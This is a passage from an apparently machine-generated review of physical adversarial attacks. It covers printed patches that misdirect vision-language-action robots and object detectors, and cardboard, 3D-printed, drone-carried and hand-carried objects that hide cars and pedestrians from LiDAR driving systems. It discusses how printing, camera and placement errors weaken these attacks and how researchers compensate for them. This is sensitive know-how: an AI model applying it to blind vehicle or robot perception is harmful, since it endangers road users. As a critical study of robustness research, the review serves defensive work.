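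Yet the patch kept working when Liu and colleagues moved it under a different object. In six tasks with two objects to move, they put the patch under the second, and the robots completed only 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The patch's effect evidently depended on its position relative to the object, not its position on the table or in the image.

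The contrast with *TAPDreamer* may come from how each patch was computed. Lu and colleagues used six frames with the patch always on the same pixels. Liu and colleagues used ten tasks, two cameras and random rotations, so their patch appeared in many parts of the image during optimisation. This is close to EOT over position, although they did not deliberately shift the patch. Their results also include some misplacement, which they do not measure, because the objects start each attempt in slightly different places while the patch stays fixed to the table.

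Other recent studies deal with patch placement or related factors without measuring placement error. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) samples random positions, skews and rotations while computing a patch, and *When Alignment Fails* (2025) inserts the patch in a fixed region of the image. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention maps to choose the patch's position before computing its pattern. For detectors, *PBCAT* (2025) notes that attackers typically fix the patch's location relative to the object's bounding box. *CDUPatch* (2025) varies a patch's size, distance and viewing angle, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares patches on a vehicle with patches laid around it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*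 still comes closest to a dense sweep of positions, using patches of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, but it tests classifiers.

No one appears to have published a sweep in steps of a few pixels or centimetres for a current detector or a vision-language-action model. Even the longer study of the white patch, which attacks six detectors, repeats the shifts only for YOLOv3, a model from 2018. For robots, one reason may be the number of simulated attempts needed. Testing eight directions at three distances would take 48,000 attempts at 2,000 per position, the number used in *TAPDreamer*. Testing the same 24 shifts on 120 pairs of images would require running a detector only 5,760 times.

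## Printing and photographing patches

Moving a patch in software leaves its colours as the attacker computed them, but printing and photographing change them. The earliest physical attack tested mainly these changes. Kurakin and colleagues altered whole photographs using the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the classifier's error. They printed the results, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the pictures to the classifier. Software used printed QR codes to straighten, crop and resize each picture to match the original, which removed most of the placement error. As Athalye and colleagues recount, the wrong labels could survive camera noise, rescaling and lighting when the phone faced the page almost squarely. Kurakin and colleagues did not try to produce a particular label or test rotated or skewed views.

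Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, with colours computed to make a classifier label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They photographed each one 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, a turtle in 2% and something else in 16%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, a baseball in 10% and something else in 31%. It classified ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

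Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer produced inaccurate colours that varied from one print to the next, so no single correction would have worked. They added colour errors to the distortions that EOT samples, multiplying each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with further ranges for lighting and camera noise. Their simulated objects averaged 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points between objects, so the baseball's score of 59% would not be unusual even without printing and does not show that printing did more damage to it. They made only one adversarial print of each object, so the 100 photographs test many viewpoints but not the variation between prints.

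### What ink and paper change

A printer can produce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut, and replaces any colour outside it with one inside. This error is systematic, so it doesn't average out across a patch. If the design contains the same bright green in a thousand places, the printer produces the same duller green in all of them.

Most printers also make intermediate shades from patterns of tiny dots, so they lose any detail finer than the dot pattern. Ink spreads as it soaks into paper, and the dots grow and merge, which darkens these shades and blurs the boundaries between colours. Wang and colleagues expect smooth art paper to preserve a pattern better than whiteboard paper, and a high-resolution printer to do better than a low-resolution one. Both expectations are plausible, but the paper reports no measurements to support them, and controlled comparisons of printers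 or papers are hard to find.

*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) tested the effect of colour error on its own, in simulation. It changed the patch's colours at random by up to a set percentage of their original values. The table shows the attack rate for a patch with the full range of brightness and for two limited to lower brightness.

| Colour drift | Full brightness range | Range of 0.35 | Range of 0.24 |
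|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| Up to 10% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| Up to 15% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 43.2% |
| Up to 20% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 27.3% |

The first two patches were equally successful with no error, but at 20% drift their success rates differed by 16 points. The errors were a percentage of each colour's value, so they were smaller on the darker patches. The gap probably arose because the darker patches succeeded by a narrower margin. The simulation may still understate the effect of a real printer, because its random errors partly cancel across neighbouring pixels and a printer's errors do not.

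### What a camera changes

A lens spreads the light from each point over several pixels. If the blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ pixels, it multiplies the contrast of stripes with a period of L pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/L²).

After a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 29% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 99%. Coarse patterns therefore tolerate blur, as they tolerate small shifts.

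The sensor adds random noise, which also affects fine detail more. If a pattern element covers 100 pixels and the noise is independent in each one, averaging them reduces the noise to a tenth of that in a single pixel. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) then adjusts the white balance, brightness and contrast, removes noise, sharpens edges and usually compresses the file. Some of these steps change the colours systematically, and noise removal can erase part of the pattern.

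In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels changed from one picture to the next. That figure includes changes too small to matter, but the largest change in each pair of pictures averaged 75 brightness levels out of 255.

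Biton and colleagues also photographed three printed patches with each camera and compared the photographs with the digital originals. More than 99% of the pixels differed, but most pixels also change between two photographs of the same scene, so the size of the difference is more useful. The square root of the summed squared differences averaged about 15,600 for a ZED2i stereo camera, 15,300 for a YI dashboard camera and 11,800 for an iPhone 16. If the pictures were compared at the same size, the iPhone's photographs were about a quarter closer to the originals than the other cameras' were. All three cameras photographed the same prints, so this gap comes from the cameras rather than the ink.

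### How much of the attack is lost

Biton and colleagues measured the combined effect of printing and photographing on two detectors. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and tested each patch in software and then as a printed sticker. They printed the stickers on heavy 300 gsm paper with a Xerox Versant 280, a professional printer that costs about $35,000. The table shows each detector's average confidence when detecting the objects from half a metre away.

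| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches kept only about a fifth to a quarter of the digital patches' effect. YOLOv3 even detected the potted plant slightly better with the printed patch (0.87) than with no patch (0.81).

However, these attacks were already weak before printing. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in only two of the ten cases, and the printed patches in none. Biton and colleagues list no penalty for unprintable colours among their settings. The drop in effectiveness after printing also includes any error in sticking the patches on by hand. The results are a warning about attacks designed without regard to printing, but they do not show how much effectiveness a stronger or better prepared attack would lose.

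### Penalising unprintable colours

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames and introduced the non-printability score (NPS), which penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives it as

NPS = Σ min ‖c − q‖²,

where the sum runs over the colours c of the patch's pixels, and the minimum is over the colours q in a set C of printable colours. Each pixel therefore adds its squared distance from the nearest printable colour.

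Suppose C contains only a dull red (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a dark grey (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared distance from pure red (1, 0, 0) is 0.12 to the dull red and 0.72 to the grey, so a pure red pixel adds 0.12 to the score, while a dull red pixel adds nothing. To reduce the score, the optimiser moves the pure red pixel towards dull red, unless the attack gains more from keeping it pure red.

The score is reliable only if the set C matches the colors the printer produces. If the printer prints the dull red as (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), the squared error in the printed color is 0.06 even though the score is zero. Shrestha and colleagues point out that studies usually take C from a generic list instead of from the printer they use.

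To test the effect of an accurate list, they computed one aerial decal using evenly spaced digital colours and another using colours measured from their own printer. They kept every other recorded setting the same and ran each optimisation three times. In simulation, the measured colours made the attack stronger against some models and weaker against others. The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 77.5% against the segmentation model DeepLabv3-R101 and from 10.6% to 14.7% against SegFormer-B0. It fell from 55.3% to 43.4% against CLIPSeg, a model that finds whatever a text prompt describes, and from 6.2% to 4.4% against the detector YOLOv8n.

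Shrestha and colleagues tested 11 more palettes and found no support for the idea that the gains arise because printable colours are fewer and duller, which leads the optimiser towards simpler patterns. Making the colours more vivid hardly changed the success rate against SegFormer-B0, and using anywhere from 3 to 32 colours produced no trend. Changing the hues had a much larger effect. Three palettes with random hues, but the same number of colours, the same lightness and similar vividness to the measured colours, achieved 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, compared with 15.1% for the measured colours. Repeated runs with the same palette typically differed by only about two percentage points.

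This exposes a weakness in NPS, which measures how far a colour will shift in printing but not whether the shift will harm the attack. Two printing errors of the same size could have very different effects on a model. Shrestha and colleagues printed only the decal with the measured colours, so they have no physical comparison of the two versions.

*DOEPatch* (2023) reports that NPS greatly reduced colour loss in a patch printed on a white cotton T-shirt. It bases this on a comparison of the patch's hues before and after printing. Hue does not include how vivid a colour is, and loss of vividness was one of the main changes Shrestha and colleagues measured. Showing that NPS reduced the colour loss would also require printing a patch optimised without it.

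### Penalising fine detail

Sharif and colleagues also added a TV penalty to keep the pattern smooth. For a patch with pixel values p, the usual form of total variation is

TV = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

In a greyscale patch of 4 by 4 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, a checkerboard has a total variation (TV) of 18.7, ignoring neighbours outside the patch. A patch with a black left half and a white right half has a TV of 4. If the camera sees the patches at half the resolution, each 2 by 2 block of pixels merges into one. The checkerboard then becomes uniform grey, while the two halves of the other patch stay black and white.

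A smooth change from black on the left to white on the right also has a TV of 4. The penalty is therefore the same for a gradual change as for one sharp edge, and it mainly discourages patterns that keep switching back and forth. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* squares the differences instead, which gives the sharp edge a penalty of 4 and the gradual change a penalty of 1.3. The attack also penalises an average brightness far from 0.5, to avoid extreme values that are hard to print. This term alone would not prevent extremes, because a patch that is half pure black and half pure white averages 0.5.

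Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured how strongly a total variation (TV) penalty smooths a patch. Their attack uses a printed pattern on the table to make a robot pick up the wrong object. It targets vision-language-action models that write out or draw an intermediate plan before moving the robot. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 100 reduced the share of fine detail in the patch from 28.3% to 0.4%. They state that the attack still worked, but give no success rates for the different weights.

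### Patches made of pixel clusters

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, build coarse structure into the patch itself. Before each test on the detector, an algorithm called SLIC groups the pixels into K clusters and gives every pixel in a cluster the same average colour. It measures the distance between a pixel and a cluster's centre as

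D = √(ωDₛ² + D_c²),

where Dₛ is their distance apart in the patch, D_c is their difference in colour, and ω sets how much position counts. When the camera moves away and neighbouring pixels merge, most of them already have the same colour, so less of the pattern should change.

Assigning pixels to clusters is an all-or-nothing choice, which normally blocks the gradients that the optimiser needs. Bagley and colleagues avoid this by holding the clusters fixed while they calculate the gradient, then giving each pixel the average gradient of its cluster. For example, if four pixels in a cluster have gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0, all four receive 1. The algorithm forms new clusters at the next step, so the boundaries can move as the colours change.

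They optimised the patches against the detector YOLOv2 and measured its average precision on photographs of people, counting its detections on clean images as 100%. A lower score means a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an earlier patch by Thys and colleagues, designed to hide people from detectors.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.2% |
| AdvPatch without NPS | 44.6% |
| AdvPatch clustered after optimisation | 30.6% |
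| AdvPatch | 25.0% |
| Clustered during optimisation, K = 4,000 | 22.2% |
| Clustered during optimisation, K = 3,600 | 16.3% |

Clustering helped only when it was part of the optimisation, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. The clustered patches beat AdvPatch without NPS by 22 to 28 points, which is the closest comparison because they do not use NPS either. They beat the standard AdvPatch by only 3 to 9 points.

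Removing NPS weakened a digital attack by almost 20 points, which is also odd because the penalty only restricts which colours the optimiser can use. If ordinary variation between runs caused the drop, a lead of 3 to 9 points could be chance. Bagley and colleagues also tried many values of K and ω, and selecting two patches from so many could exaggerate the patches' advantage. In the same digital tests, adding a TV penalty made almost no difference, perhaps because the clusters had already removed most of the fine detail.

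For the physical tests, they displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. This kept the position, size and lighting the same while they switched patches, which would be difficult with prints. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. The clustered patches lowered the detector's confidence more than AdvPatch did at most distances and angles.

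The results contained large spikes, and all the patches tended to weaken with distance. If resistance to rescaling explains the advantage, the gap between the patches should grow as the camera moves away, but Bagley and colleagues do not report such a trend. Because the patches were shown on a screen instead of printed, the trial supports clustering as a remedy for capture error but does not test it against printing error. In a separate trial with real people, the clustered patch and AdvPatch both usually failed when the person moved or turned.

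### Learning what the printer and camera do

An attacker can also predict how a pattern will look in a photograph and optimise the predicted version. Huang and colleagues print a board of known colours, photograph it, and train a small neural network to predict each recorded colour from the original. The network maps a colour's three values to three new ones through two layers of 16 units, with only 387 parameters in total. During optimisation, the patch's colours pass through this network before the software fits the patch to the table's perspective.

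A board measures the printer, paper, lighting and camera together, so the attacker does not need to know which of them caused an error. But the correction may no longer apply if any of them changes. The correction also treats each pixel separately, so it cannot account for lens blur or ink spreading into a neighbouring colour.

In 13 of 15 trials with a printed patch 20 cm square, the robot's plan went wrong at least once. In five of the 15, the robot picked up a knife instead of a carrot. Huang and colleagues show that calibration made the simulated pictures look more like the real ones, and say that leaving it out substantially weakens the attack. They report no success rate for a patch printed without calibration, so the size of its effect is unknown.

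Jan et al. (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, use an image-to-image network to predict how a whole digital image will look after it is printed and photographed. Because the network can use neighbouring pixels, it can in principle learn blur and ink spread as well as colour. They took more than 3,000 photographs and found that their attack outperformed existing ones by a large margin. This is stronger evidence than simulated images that resemble real photographs, because it compares the success of physical attacks. But the comparison is between complete methods, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the network's treatment of colour, blur or noise.

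Biton and colleagues project a patch onto the object, photograph it, adjust the patch and repeat, so the real colours and noise affect every step and don't have to be predicted. In one demonstration, a digital patch reduced Faster R-CNN's confidence in a cup from 1.0 to 0.4, but a printed copy left it at 1.0. A patch optimised with the projector hid the cup completely. This shows that optimising with the real equipment helps, but not that a printed patch could do the same. The method needs a suitable surface and works better on light ones.

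### Different cameras

A patch tuned to one camera may fail on another. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, trained a network to imitate a camera's ISP, with adjustable settings. One part of their method changes the patch to hide a person, while another changes the camera settings to make the person visible again. If L is the detector's confidence, p is the patch and θ stands for the camera settings, the contest amounts to

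minimise over p the maximum over θ of L(p, θ).

EOT would instead minimise the average over a range of settings, so the patch could still always fail on a few cameras. Optimising the patch for the worst settings should avoid that, provided the imitation ISP covers the processing real cameras do.

Wei and colleagues tested their patch and an earlier attack, T-SEA, on two cameras and four smartphones in a controlled scene. They report that their patch hid people on all six devices. This directly tests whether an attack works on different cameras, but the devices also differ in their lenses and sensors, so the trial doesn't show that the image signal processor (ISP) alone caused T-SEA's failures.

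Camera resolution may matter less than it seems. Wang and colleagues suggest a 30.4-megapixel Canon camera would lose less of a pattern than a 24.2-megapixel one, but the Canon has only about 12% more pixels in each direction, and many detectors shrink the picture to less than one megapixel before processing it.

### Separating the printer from the camera

Researchers disagree about whether printing or photographing a patch weakens it more. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested patches on "paper dolls", which are printed photographs of people dressed in separately printed patches. Patches on the dolls performed only slightly better than large posters and clearly worse than digital patches. The paper describes its printouts as very accurate and attributes most of the loss to the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression. Biton and colleagues name inaccurate printed colours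 as a key cause, alongside noise in the recorded images.

Every physical patch in both experiments was both printed and photographed, so neither experiment can settle the question. The claim in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* also depends on how accurate its prints were. Shrestha and colleagues measured large colour errors with a scanner, which is a reason to doubt the claim, although their prints came from a different printer.

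Colour error is the easiest of these to isolate, since a scanner can measure it and software can simulate its effect on an attack. The pictures of an unchanging scene measure camera noise separately, but not how much it weakens a patch. None of these studies isolates lens blur, because tests at different distances combine it with lower resolution and the camera's processing.

Comparisons between printed patches are also rare. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of their patch, enlarged to a 57 by 43 cm tablecloth. They optimised one pixel by pixel and produced the other with a neural network that tends to generate smooth images. The pixel version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and the smoother one in 17, a difference well within chance. The smoother pattern, which they chose to make the tablecloth look more natural, therefore brought no clear gain in robustness. Both versions had colour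 calibration, so the comparison did not test whether calibration helped.

Researchers could separate printing errors from camera errors by testing the same patch as a digital image, a scan of a print, a photograph of a screen and a photograph of a print. The scan would include the printer's errors but almost none of the camera's, and the photograph of the screen would include the camera's errors but none from ink or paper. Repeating all four tests with a patch optimised without NPS, TV or calibration would show which errors each remedy reduces.

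## Building attack objects and scanning them with LiDAR

A camera records the whole visible surface of a patch, but a LiDAR measures a built object only where its beams land. At a distance d, two neighbouring beams with an angle α between them are

d · tan α

apart. With 0.2 degrees between beams, the gap at 50 m is 17.5 cm. With 2 degrees, a common spacing for sensors with 16 beams, it is already 42 cm at 12 m.

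Suppose an attack depends on a horizontal strip of cardboard 18 cm high, 12 m from a LiDAR sensor whose beams are 42 cm apart vertically at that distance. If the beams are equally likely to fall at any height, the chance that one hits the strip is 18/42, or 43%. For a strip 14 cm high, it is 33%. The gap between beams shrinks as the sensor approaches, and closer than about 5 m at least one beam always hits the 18 cm strip.

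These probabilities apply across different set-ups, not across successive scans of one set-up. If the sensor and the strip both stay still, a beam that misses the strip misses it on every scan. But if a car's nose dips by 1 degree under braking, the sensor's beams drop by 21 cm at 12 m, which is half the gap between beams. An object with exactly the right shape and position can therefore still lose part of its effect.

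### Flat faces in place of scattered points

In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who designed AdvLo) tried to make attack objects less dependent on where the beams land. The effect of an optimised mesh like Tu and colleagues' depends on the positions of its vertices, which are scattered over the surface. Real beams mostly hit the faces between the vertices, so the sensor returns a different point cloud from the one the attacker designed.

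The difference depends on the surface's slope. If the surface's depth changes by s centimetres for each centimetre of height, a beam that lands h centimetres above a vertex returns a depth that is wrong by about s·h centimetres. On the side of a spike with s = 2, a 5 cm miss produces a 10 cm error in depth. On a flat, upright face s is zero, so the depth stays correct until the beam passes the edge of the face.

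The method first simulates scans of the mesh from several distances. At each distance, it looks for the scan with the fewest points that still fools the detector, and keeps the vertices that produced those points. It then stretches each vertex into a flat face and joins neighbouring faces into a surface shaped like a folding screen. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues stretched the vertices only vertically, because a LiDAR's points are much closer together horizontally. Each exact height in the design thus becomes a range of heights that return nearly the same depth.

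As a simple check on the idea, they scanned a plastic figurine and a box on a desk while moving the sensor back and forth. The figurine's point cloud changed a lot and the box's hardly changed, but the paper gives no measurements.

Their main tests used a driving simulator. They generated 200 meshes against each of two detectors and attached them to the back of a simulated car. All the meshes had hidden the car digitally at 15 m, and the table shows how many still hid it when a simulated LiDAR scanned them.

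| Detector and object | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars, rebuilt | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN, original | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN, rebuilt | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

More than half of the original meshes failed against PointPillars at 15 m, the distance they were designed for, even without manufacturing error. Rebuilding them with flat faces recovered most of that loss. At 16 m, the rebuilt objects' success rate against PointPillars halved, and they outperformed the originals by only 6.5 percentage points. Flat faces help the sensor record the intended point cloud, but that isn't enough if the cloud fools the detector only from about 15 m.

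### Moving towards the object

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also tested five objects while a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo 7.0 drove towards them. The success rate is the share of frames in which Apollo missed the target car. Each run began at one of three distances and ended 2 m away. The table averages the results for the five objects.

| Start of run | Original | Rebuilt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
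| 10 m | 59.2% | 97.9% | 38.6 points |
| 15 m | 66.4% | 88.2% | 21.8 points |
| 20 m | 70.5% | 86.2% | 15.7 points |

*AE-Morpher* reports an average improvement of 38.64 points in its abstract, but that figure comes only from the shortest runs. The longer runs suggest that rebuilding helped mainly at close range. If results over the last 8 m were the same in every run, the original objects hid the car for about 80% of the stretch from 20 m to 10 m and the rebuilt ones for about 77%, so the whole gain would come from the last 8 m. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues give a braking distance of 15 m at 50 km/h, so a car at that speed that first detects an obstacle 10 m ahead cannot stop in time.

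The tests at fixed distances showed the opposite pattern, with large gains at 14 m and 15 m and almost none at 10 m. Five objects may be too few to represent the 200. In further runs, the car approached in the neighbouring lane, and the gain was about 24 points from all three starting distances. The advantage of flat faces is therefore fairly consistent on average, but how it depends on distance remains unclear.

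The rebuilt objects achieved this with much less material. Seen from behind, they covered 0.8 to 1.0 square metres, while the originals covered 2.5 to 3.3, about as much as the back of a car. Making the layers taller raised the success rate further, as expected from the beam arithmetic.

### The cardboard versions

For the physical trials, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues cut their objects from cardboard and scanned them with a 16-beam LiDAR sensor. At night, they put one on the roof of a car and moved the sensor slowly towards it from about 12 m away. PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of frames, but always detected it when a plain piece of cardboard was on the roof instead. In daylight, they put another object on the boot lid of a different car and moved the sensor from 12 m to 3 m away. The attack success rate was 80.8%.

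The layers were about 14 cm high in the night trial and 18 cm in the daytime one, which the paper suggests may explain part of the difference. A calculation from the beam spacing supports this. With beams 2 degrees apart, the chance that a beam hits a given layer, averaged over distances from 12 m to 3 m, is 60% for 14 cm layers and 72% for 18 cm layers. But the car and the object's position on it also changed, so the two trials can't isolate the effect of layer height.

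The real trials also can't show that flat faces caused the success. The plain cardboard shows only that the shape mattered, and there was no physical version of an original mesh for comparison. An original mesh failed a commercial check for 3D printing, partly because its surface intersected itself in many places.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues name placement as one reason the real objects did worse than the simulated ones. In the simulator, they could attach an object anywhere on the car, but tape often could not hold the real one in the best position. Both cardboard trials therefore include a placement error, whose size the paper does not report, but the attack still worked in most frames.

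### 3D-printed objects

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* tested a printed object that lay on the road and hid only itself. Apollo missed it in all 36 frames. When a plain box of the same size was put in the same place, Apollo detected it in 12 of 18 frames. Because Apollo missed the box in a third of frames without any attack, the computed shape accounts for about two thirds of the printed object's success.

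Before printing, they tested the method's tolerance in simulation. One shape stayed hidden at all nine points of a grid with 50 cm spacing, and another stayed hidden when they turned it by up to 10 degrees either way. These are large tolerances for an object of this size, although each shape's optimisation had included the positions or angles tested. The attack succeeded in 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle for objects 50 cm across, but in only 23 of 45 for objects 75 cm across, because more beams hit a larger object and give the detector more evidence.

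Several of the same researchers then attacked a camera and a LiDAR together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a single 3D object, since its shape changes both the camera image and the point cloud. The researchers printed a distorted 75 cm cube at full size and drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around it on a quiet road. Apollo 2.5's LiDAR model missed the distorted cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected a plain cube in 84 of 99. They then lost access to the car, so this trial tested only the LiDAR.

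Their digital tests give some idea of how much the exact shape matters. They started from a traffic cone 1 m high and let the optimiser move each vertex by up to 2 cm along each axis. Neither sensor detected the resulting cones in any of the 100 recorded scenes. The success rate fell to 93% with a 1 cm limit and 76% with a 0.5 cm limit. Random changes of about the same size as the 2 cm version hid the cone in only 8 scenes, so the attack evidently depends on which small changes are made.

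Changes of this size should survive 3D printing, but cutting or bending a cone by hand could introduce errors as large as the changes themselves. Cao and colleagues did not measure an adversarial cone's tolerance directly by adding random errors to the finished shape. It is also unclear whether the sensor can detect the smallest changes, because 0.5 cm is less than the typical scatter in a range reading.

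Optimising the cones over position and rotation with EOT raised their success rate from about 80% to about 96%. The tests covered three bands of distance between 5 m and 35 m, with cones up to 10 cm to either side of the lane's centre, and the rates were similar in each band. The digital trials of the rooftop mesh did not include this comparison, though a cone standing alone on the road, unlike the mesh, does not have to stay aligned with a car.

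### A miniature road

To test both sensors physically, Cao and colleagues built a 1:6.67 scale road with a printed cone 15 cm high. They used a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR, and multiplied the LiDAR's measurements by 6.67 to match a full-size road. They placed the cone at 20 random positions within a square 6 cm wide, equivalent to 40 cm at full scale.

Both sensors missed the adversarial cone at 18 of the 20 positions. An older LiDAR model, which was not used to compute the cone's shape, missed it at 17. The two-sensor system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the same positions, and the older model detected one at 16. Counting only the positions where each system detected the ordinary cone, the two-sensor system missed the adversarial cone at 18 of 19 and the older model missed it at 14 of 16.

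This is the best physical evidence here on placement, because the researchers placed the object 20 separate times. The attack succeeded 18 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97% for the success rate. All the positions were equivalent to 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors, in the area where the systems detected the ordinary cone most reliably, so the result does not cover long range.

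Scaling preserves the angles between beams, so the number of beams that hit the cone stays the same, but it enlarges the sensor's errors. A range error of 1 cm in the laboratory becomes 6.7 cm after scaling, which makes the miniature trial a harsher test of capture error than a real road would be. The printer's precision of 0.38 mm becomes 2.5 mm, which is still small compared with the changes to the cone's shape.

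### Two drones

AdvLo's physical trial is the main test of attacks that depend on position instead of shape. Zhu and colleagues recorded scans while driving towards a car from different directions. They then searched for two positions above the car that lowered PIXOR's confidence across all those scans, and flew a drone to each. The victim car approached the target car at about 2 m per second, from 30 m to 5 m away, in two places. The table shows the share of the 801 frames in which PIXOR missed the target car.

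| Approach | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 83% | 85% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| From behind | 82% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| From the right | 79% | 85% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The direction made little difference, but the attack weakened as the victim came closer and the target car returned more points.

The near-perfect results at long range are less convincing than the lower percentages at 5 to 15 m. The sensor's 64 beams covered 45 degrees, which puts them about 0.7 degrees apart, or 31 cm at 25 m. At that distance, beams can pass above and below a small drone without touching it. The target car would catch only about five rows of points, so PIXOR might have missed it in some frames even without the drones. Zhu and colleagues show one scan from each place in which PIXOR found the car before the drones arrived, but they do not report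 how often it found the car over a whole drive without drones.

Hovering drones also drift, and the cardboard hanging below one of them could swing. Unlike frames of a fixed object, the frames from a single drive therefore include a range of small placement errors. The high success rate is consistent with the wide adversarial regions in the digital trials, but without a record of the drones' positions, the drift could have been 5 cm or 50 cm.

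### Moving the cardboard on purpose

In the segmentation study, Zhu and colleagues also tested placement error. After the run with three pieces of cardboard around a parked car, they moved each piece up to 30 cm in a random direction and drove toward the car again, from 20 m to 5 m away. The share of the car's points that were mislabeled fell from 97.7% over 70 frames to 96.0% over 69 frames. Beyond 10 m, the car disappeared completely in 41 of 46 frames, compared with 44 of 47 before the move.

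The same size shift did much more damage in the software trials, where the average success rate fell from 83% to 61%. The physical attack may have had more margin before the shift. Another possible reason is that the software figure averages 20 scenes and many random shifts, while the physical trial tested one new arrangement in one scene. If 30 cm shifts made about a quarter of arrangements fail and barely affected the rest, the software average would fall about as much as it did, but a single physical test would still have about a three in four chance of succeeding.

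The pieces may also have moved only slightly in the new arrangement. Zhu and colleagues give 30 cm as the maximum but do not report how far each piece moved. If three pieces each moved 5 cm, the result would be much weaker evidence of robustness than if each moved 28 cm.

In the same scene, replacing the cardboard with two traffic signs and a billboard at the original positions gave a rate of 95.8% over 65 frames, which supports the claim that the shape hardly matters. Approaching from different directions gave 96.0% over 210 frames. But when another car drove past the parked one, the rate fell to 72.3% over 76 frames. The passing car, which the attacker did not control, therefore lowered the rate far more than misplacing the cardboard did. The drone study reports almost no effect from a passing car, but illustrates this with a single detection result.

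### Objects that people can carry

Large 3D prints are expensive. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues found a printer that can make objects of about 60 by 58 by 38 cm priced at $29,999. Phy3DAdvGen, the attack that *OBJVanish* introduces, avoids printing by combining everyday objects such as umbrellas, boxes and backpacks to hide a pedestrian.

The attack searches over descriptions instead of vertices. Each description contains a verb, an object and a pose, such as a person holding an umbrella on their head. A generative model turns the description into a 3D figure, and a simulated LiDAR scans it. The detector's confidence then guides the choice of the next description. Finally, the attack approximates the best figure using a set of 13 real objects.

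The field test used a parked car with a 128-beam LiDAR. Five people took part, one of them carrying the objects, and the attack used ten poses. The success rate against six detectors was 82% to 91% when that person walked towards the car and 72% to 83% when they walked across the sensor's view. With 32 beams instead of 128, the success rate rose to 91% to 96%.

Fewer beams thus helped this attack, while wide gaps between beams are the problem that *AE-Morpher* tries to solve. The difference probably arises because a computed shape works only if enough beams hit it, but a box or an umbrella can also work by covering the person or blurring their outline. With fewer beams, the detector has less of the person left to recognise.

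A person can't reproduce a computer-generated pose exactly, so the field test must include both placement and shape errors. The researchers do not measure how closely the real poses matched the designs, but a comparison of search methods suggests that a close match may not be essential. Randomly chosen descriptions had an average success rate of 71.0% across the six detectors, compared with 87.7% for fully optimised ones. Most of the effect seems to come from carrying a bulky object at all, and many different arrangements work.

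The field results lack the baseline needed to confirm this, which is how often the detectors missed the same people when they carried nothing or carried the objects in an ordinary way. In one simulated scene, the detectors missed between 9% and 19% of unaltered pedestrians.

*OBJVanish* also cites Yang and colleagues' 2021 study of adversarial roadside objects, and groups it with attacks that insert a ready-made structure into a scene and then refine its shape or appearance. Placing an object at the roadside is a different problem from placing one on a car's roof, because a roadside object's position relative to the target changes whenever the target moves.

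### Simulation as a substitute for building

Cheng and colleagues argue for relying mostly on simulation. Their July 2025 study includes one physical demonstration, with a small car, a 3D-printed object and a real LiDAR, but gives no success rate. They left physical trials out of their standard tests because these are complex and expensive and lack common procedures. The demonstration shows that an object designed in simulation can work on a real sensor, but one success is not enough to tell how often it would work or how accurately the simulation predicts the effect of errors.

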